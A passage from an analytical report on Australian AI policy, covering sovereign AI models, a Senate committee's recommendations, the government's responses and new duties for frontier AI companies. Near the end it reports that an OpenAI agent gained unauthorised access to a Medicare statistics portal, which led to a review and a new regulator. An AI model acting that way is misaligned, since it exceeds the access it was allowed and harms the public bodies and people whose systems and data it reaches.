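How much protection a weaker Australian model would offer depends on its use. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* recommends the French approach of building capable models below the frontier and running them on infrastructure under national control. Losing access to American AI would then inconvenience the government but not stop it from working. This argument is persuasive for drafting letters or processing forms, but less so for defence, where the United States Studies Centre's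 *Sovereignty through managed dependence* points out that an adversary may have a better model. An attacker could use that model to find flaws in Australian software that the Australian model had missed. Shen's answer is to influence how the United States shares its models with allies, although that would be difficult with a government that had just cut them off.

The Australian Academy of Science, which represents leading researchers, wants specialised models for fighting bushfires, improving health and protecting the Great Barrier Reef. In *To make AI work for Australia's interests*, the Academy presents the loss of access in June as a reason to invest in them. These resemble the smaller models the Productivity Commission favoured. They may well be worth having, but a bushfire model would not help a programmer who had lost access to Fable.

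The federal government uses "sovereign" more loosely than Davis did. In its *National AI Plan* (2025), it promised to build sovereign capability in AI. *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper on data centres from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes this as developing AI in Australia, partnering with the companies that make frontier models, and adopting AI across the economy. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reported that the government wanted frontier training to take place in Australia, with its cyber chief pushing for Anthropic and OpenAI.

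An American model trained in an Australian data centre could count towards sovereign capability under that definition without meeting any of Davis's three criteria. Its owner could control it, train it on foreign data for a global market, and tell the government little about how it was trained. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has warned against Australia becoming merely "a data warehouse for AI products made overseas", according to Open Forum's *In search of sovereign AI capability*. Whether that happens will depend largely on the conditions the government sets for foreign companies.

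Local companies and AI experts want more than hosting. In October 2026 they urged a Senate committee to back domestic AI built from the ground up (Hendry, 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). They wanted the government to buy from Australian companies even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. Many of them would profit from such a policy, but a guaranteed customer would also address van den Hengel's hardest problem, finding buyers for a model that is not the best available.

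Sovereign Australia AI launched in September 2025 with plans to build two language models, Ginan and Australis, and at least A$10 million set aside for copyrighted material, according to Pollock (2025), in *Sovereign Australia AI launches to bring LLM creation onshore*. The company aims to make its models as large as many foreign frontier models. Size is a poor guide to quality, but the attempt may provide better evidence of feasibility than CSIRO's calculation.

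*Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026), from the think tank Tech Policy Design Institute, partly provides the independent analysis that Davis asked for. Like Davis, the institute objects to treating sovereignty as all or nothing. It has assessed Australia's strengths and weaknesses across 103 AI capabilities, which could help a government decide where to spend money, but a decision on an Australian foundation model would still need its own costing.

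## What the committee and the government did with the evidence

By the time the Senate committee reported, the government had set out the main choices on regulation. Its industry department received 510 submissions to a consultation in mid-2023, including the one from Davis, Farthing and Santow. In January 2024 the government conceded that existing laws did too little to prevent AI harms, and said it would consider binding duties for high-risk systems. According to the Parliament of Australia chapter on regulation, most industry groups in that consultation wanted stronger existing laws or guidance, while academics and consumer groups were more likely to want new laws or an AI Act. HTI had asked the government to strengthen existing laws and also pass new ones.

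In February 2024 the industry minister announced a temporary AI expert group to advise on the definition of high-risk AI, possible guardrails and ways to enforce them. A seat on the group would have given Davis or Santow a more direct route into policy than a Senate hearing. The chapter describes the members as experts in fields such as law, ethics and technology but does not name them, so it does not show whether either took part. The group was due to finish on 30 June, but Senator Pocock, commenting on the final report, wrote that the group ended in September, when the government published its guardrails paper.

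### Three ways to impose the guardrails

The paper's ten duties dealt with matters such as bias in data, human oversight, decisions made with AI and ways for people to challenge the results. The government asked for views on three ways to give the duties legal force:

- Option 1, the domain-specific approach: Parliament would add the guardrails to the existing laws for each area.
- Option 2, the framework approach: Parliament would pass a framework law and amend existing laws to go with it.
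- Option 3, the whole-of-economy approach: Parliament would pass a new AI Act that applied across the economy.

Suppose FastCash, the fictional lender, uses an AI tool to choose borrowers, and another company uses a similar tool to rank job applicants. Under Option 1, FastCash would have to follow the guardrails once Parliament added them to credit law, but the other company might have no such duties until Parliament also amended employment law. Option 2 would give both areas common definitions and duties, but would still depend on amending both laws. Under Option 3, the new Act would bind both companies directly.

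The paper's list of gaps in the law resembles HTI's. Many existing laws assume that a human makes each decision, and people's chances of redress depend on how much they can find out about the system. Vihaan Anad had the same difficulty with FastCash. HTI had made a similar argument to the same department a year earlier, but many of the other 509 submissions could have included it too.

### Which evidence the committee cited

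Davis's evidence features most in the final report's third chapter, on the AI industry, where nine footnotes cite his written answer, mostly for the three meanings of "sovereign" and the possible benefits of an Australian model. The committee also reported his advice against a "moonshot". When giving its own view, it said it agreed with the Productivity Commission "among other submitters", but did not name Davis.

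Davis may be one of those others. But the committee's stated reasons were the cost of a national model, the difficulty of competing with global companies and the danger of commercial failure. For these it drew mainly on CSIRO, Monash University and the Australian Research Data Commons. Davis's clearest contribution was his set of categories, which the committee used to explain what a sovereign model might be.

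The committee's discussion of how to regulate AI, in chapter 2, cites neither Davis nor HTI. The committee took its reasons mainly from the government's guardrails paper and from responses to it, including those of the Law Council and the Tech Council. HTI had also responded to the paper, so the committee could have read its views there, but it credited none of them to HTI. The footnotes to chapter 3 also do not cite Submission 69, HTI's main written evidence to the inquiry.

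Santow, who had also given oral evidence on 21 May 2024, fared better in the fifth chapter, *Automated decision-making*, where the committee used two of his points. He argued that for a decision to be "interpretable", people should be able to follow the system's reasoning and tell whether the decision complies with the relevant technical or legal requirements. The committee's own conclusions include the second condition in almost the same words, applied to government decisions. That passage has no footnote, and the NSW Council for Civil Liberties had made a related argument about legal requirements. But the committee, like Santow, referred to technical requirements as well, which is the best evidence that HTI influenced its reasoning.

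Santow also said that regulators needed an "uplift" to equip them to apply existing law to AI. The committee placed this among the evidence from people who preferred existing regulators to a new AI body. That was a little misleading, because HTI's 2023 submission had asked for both better-equipped regulators and an AI Commissioner. In its evidence to the committee, the Human Rights Commission proposed a similar commissioner. Neither of the chapter's two recommendations called for a commissioner or extra help for existing regulators.

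Those two recommendations, numbers 11 and 12, do overlap with HTI's agenda. The committee wanted people to have a right to ask for meaningful information about largely automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. HTI had asked for AI decisions with similar effects to be explainable. The committee also wanted a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services and a body to monitor them. However, it took the first proposal from a review of the Privacy Act and the second from the Royal Commission into robodebt, and credited both.

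The committee's interim report of October 2024 was about elections and recommended, among other things, applying the guardrails to AI used in electoral or political settings. The same month, HTI sent the government a test for high-risk AI that also counted harm to democracy, but it seems unlikely that either document influenced the other.

### How the recommendations compare with what Davis and HTI wanted

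The committee's Recommendation 1 called for a dedicated AI Act, in line with Option 3. The committee rejected Option 1 because separate amendments would produce inconsistent rules and could widen existing gaps. It saw merit in both other options, but thought piecemeal reform would leave some rights not covered by any law and force Parliament to keep updating many statutes. It admitted that an AI Act might duplicate existing duties.

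This choice was consistent with HTI's advice to the government that either Option 2 or Option 3 could work. The committee also accepted that Parliament would need to amend particular laws, which brought its Act closer to HTI's original framework proposal. The bigger difference is that Recommendations 1 to 3 contain no equivalent of HTI's presumption of liability or its "piggy-back" provision, the parts of its scheme that would have helped someone like Anad in court.

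In Recommendation 2 the committee proposed defining high-risk uses by principles, with a non-exhaustive list of examples. It thought a list alone would miss new uses and principles alone would leave companies unsure of their duties. HTI also favoured principles, in the form of its matrix, and would have let a minister declare particular systems high-risk. The committee's list would probably work better at the start, because HTI's unweighted factors leave more room for disagreement, but a minister could respond faster to unforeseen uses. A law could include both the list and the ministerial power.

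The committee went further than HTI in Recommendation 3, which would put all general-purpose models on the high-risk list, however people used them. Under HTI's matrix, a model's likely effects would be assessed before it was called high-risk.

The committee based much of its case for this on how the big technology companies had behaved. Amazon would not disclose specific sources of its training data. Meta did not answer whether it had trained its models on private messages from Messenger and WhatsApp. The committee also cited a May 2024 Stanford University transparency index, which scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 49 out of 100, Google's Gemini at 47 and Amazon's Titan at 41.

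These are good reasons to make large developers disclose more, but weaker reasons to call every general-purpose model high-risk, because that label is a judgement about the harm a model could do. The committee also mentioned the breadth and scale of the models' possible uses, which is a better argument for its position. But it dismissed complaints about the burden by saying that companies able to build such models could afford to comply, which is true of Google but less obviously true of an Australian start-up trying to train its first model.

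Recommendation 4, which called for more support for sovereign AI in areas where Australia already had an advantage, is therefore in some tension with Recommendation 3. Davis had anticipated part of the problem when he said that sovereign models would need clear laws. He preferred a range of policies to a single big project, and the committee's suggestions for supporting the industry, such as high-performance computing, access to public data and better training for workers, fit that preference. The committee did not take up his most specific request, which was for an independent expert study. It added a focus on "unique First Nations perspectives", which was not in anything it quoted from him.

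### The senators who wanted less, or more

Two Coalition senators, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, dissented. According to the Australian Senate, they did not necessarily oppose an AI Act but wanted it only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They relied on the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute and DIGI. Like DIGI, they disagreed with HTI mostly about timing.

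The Coalition senators also thought that sufficiently robust principles would make a list of high-risk uses redundant, which was an argument against both Recommendations 2 and 3. They were right in theory, but in practice a company has to know whether it is covered before it can comply, and the senators did not explain how it could work that out from principles alone. They agreed that sovereign capability was important and accused the government of having done nothing about AI for two years.

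The Greens were disappointed that the report contained no overall strategy. They thought its focus on high-risk AI neglected ordinary uses, which all carry some risk even though many are beneficial. They proposed allowing automated decisions without human involvement only where the people affected would be better off. This rule is much stricter than a duty to explain, because FastCash would break it by refusing Anad automatically, even if it gave him a full and accurate explanation.

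Pocock, who had asked Davis about the cost of a national model, supported all of the committee's recommendations but wanted faster action. He called on the government to introduce a guardrails bill in the next sitting period and to fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. His case for the centre relied on evidence from Greg Sadler of the Good Ancestors Project, who had told the committee that Australia needed an institute like Britain's to study the risks of frontier models.

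### The government's answer

The government did not introduce the dedicated Act. It released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, with three goals: to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. On regulation, it would continue to build on existing laws. Its formal response to the committee, in April 2026, took the same line. The Australian Government grouped its answers by theme and did not formally accept or reject each recommendation, so its position on the four main ones has to come from what it offered instead:

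| Committee's recommendation | Government's response, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. A dedicated AI Act | Existing laws remain the foundation, with separate reforms on privacy, online safety and other subjects |
| 2. High-risk uses defined by principles and a list | No definition; the government calls its approach practical and risk-based |
| 3. General-purpose models on the list | No list; a new AI Safety Institute will monitor and test frontier models but will not regulate them |
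| 4. More support for sovereign AI | Support for specialised uses in areas such as health care and farming, and a new round of research grants |

This effectively rejects the first three. The government did not commit even to Option 1, which would have put the guardrails into existing laws and which the committee had thought too weak. Its approach is closest to the Coalition senators' dissent. The government also agrees with HTI about starting from existing laws, but leaves out the framework legislation that HTI wanted alongside them.

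The AI Safety Institute, with A$29.8 million over four years, has some of the functions HTI wanted for an AI Commissioner. It will watch for new risks, advise ministers and regulators, and help them keep the law up to date. But it more closely resembles what Pocock and Sadler proposed. HTI's commissioner would have concentrated on AI across government and business, while the institute's testing focuses on frontier models.

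The government mostly agreed with Recommendation 4. It claimed a competitive edge in specialised AI for health care, agriculture and advanced manufacturing, and was exploring how to open valuable public datasets to developers. Some of the support it listed already existed, such as the A$17 million network of centres to help small businesses adopt AI, which dates from 2023. The main addition was an "AI Accelerator", which would fund partnerships between businesses and researchers in 2026 and 2027. There was no plan for a government-built foundation model, as Davis had advised, and no sign of the independent study he had recommended.

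After a wide consultation that included HTI's January 2025 paper, the government promised a framework for automated decisions that would apply whether or not a system used AI. It was also considering the right to an explanation, but as part of its work on government services, so people refused by a private lender might not benefit. From 10 December 2026, a smaller privacy reform will require companies covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions they largely automate and the personal information they use. Anad could then learn that FastCash automated its lending decisions, but not why it turned him down.

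### New rules for frontier companies

The government changed direction within months. On 15 July 2026, in *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) promised mandatory national standards for AI, with legislation intended for early 2027. SBS described this as a move away from the earlier light-touch approach. But the standards he outlined differed from the committee's guardrails and dealt mainly with data centres and copyright. Large data centres would have to underwrite new power supplies and pay for extra water infrastructure, and artists would control whether developers could train AI on their work. Albanese also ruled out trying to legislate for every risk, which he thought would drive investment away.

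Ministers then listed their AI safety priorities, which included a digital duty of care, a second round of privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks and the framework for government decisions, according to Fraser (2026), writing for a research centre on automated decision-making. Several of these matter to HTI, but the Australian Government presented them as existing work that it was speeding up, and most were already in its April response.

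The larger change came after a security breach. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government commissioned a rapid review in September, and on 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. As reported in Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), he announced legislation that would require frontier AI companies operating in Australia to:

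- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents

A new regulator would enforce these duties and could impose significant penalties. The review had asked the government to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. The plan also includes risk assessments and continuing disclosure of companies' safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

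This comes closest to the third of the committee's first three recommendations. It would place special duties on the developers of the most powerful models because of what those models can do, regardless of who uses them. But it is narrower, since "frontier" companies are only some of those that make general-purpose models. The duties Xinhua and White describe also do not include disclosing training data, the subject on which the technology companies had most frustrated the senators.

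The resemblance is weak evidence that the committee, let alone HTI, persuaded the government. In April the government had declined to impose such duties, and it announced them about two months after commissioning a review of the breach. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) describes the regulator as a response to the breach. The regulator would have the enforcement powers that HTI's proposed commissioner lacked, but a much narrower remit. FastCash does not develop frontier models, so the new duties would not cover its treatment of Anad.
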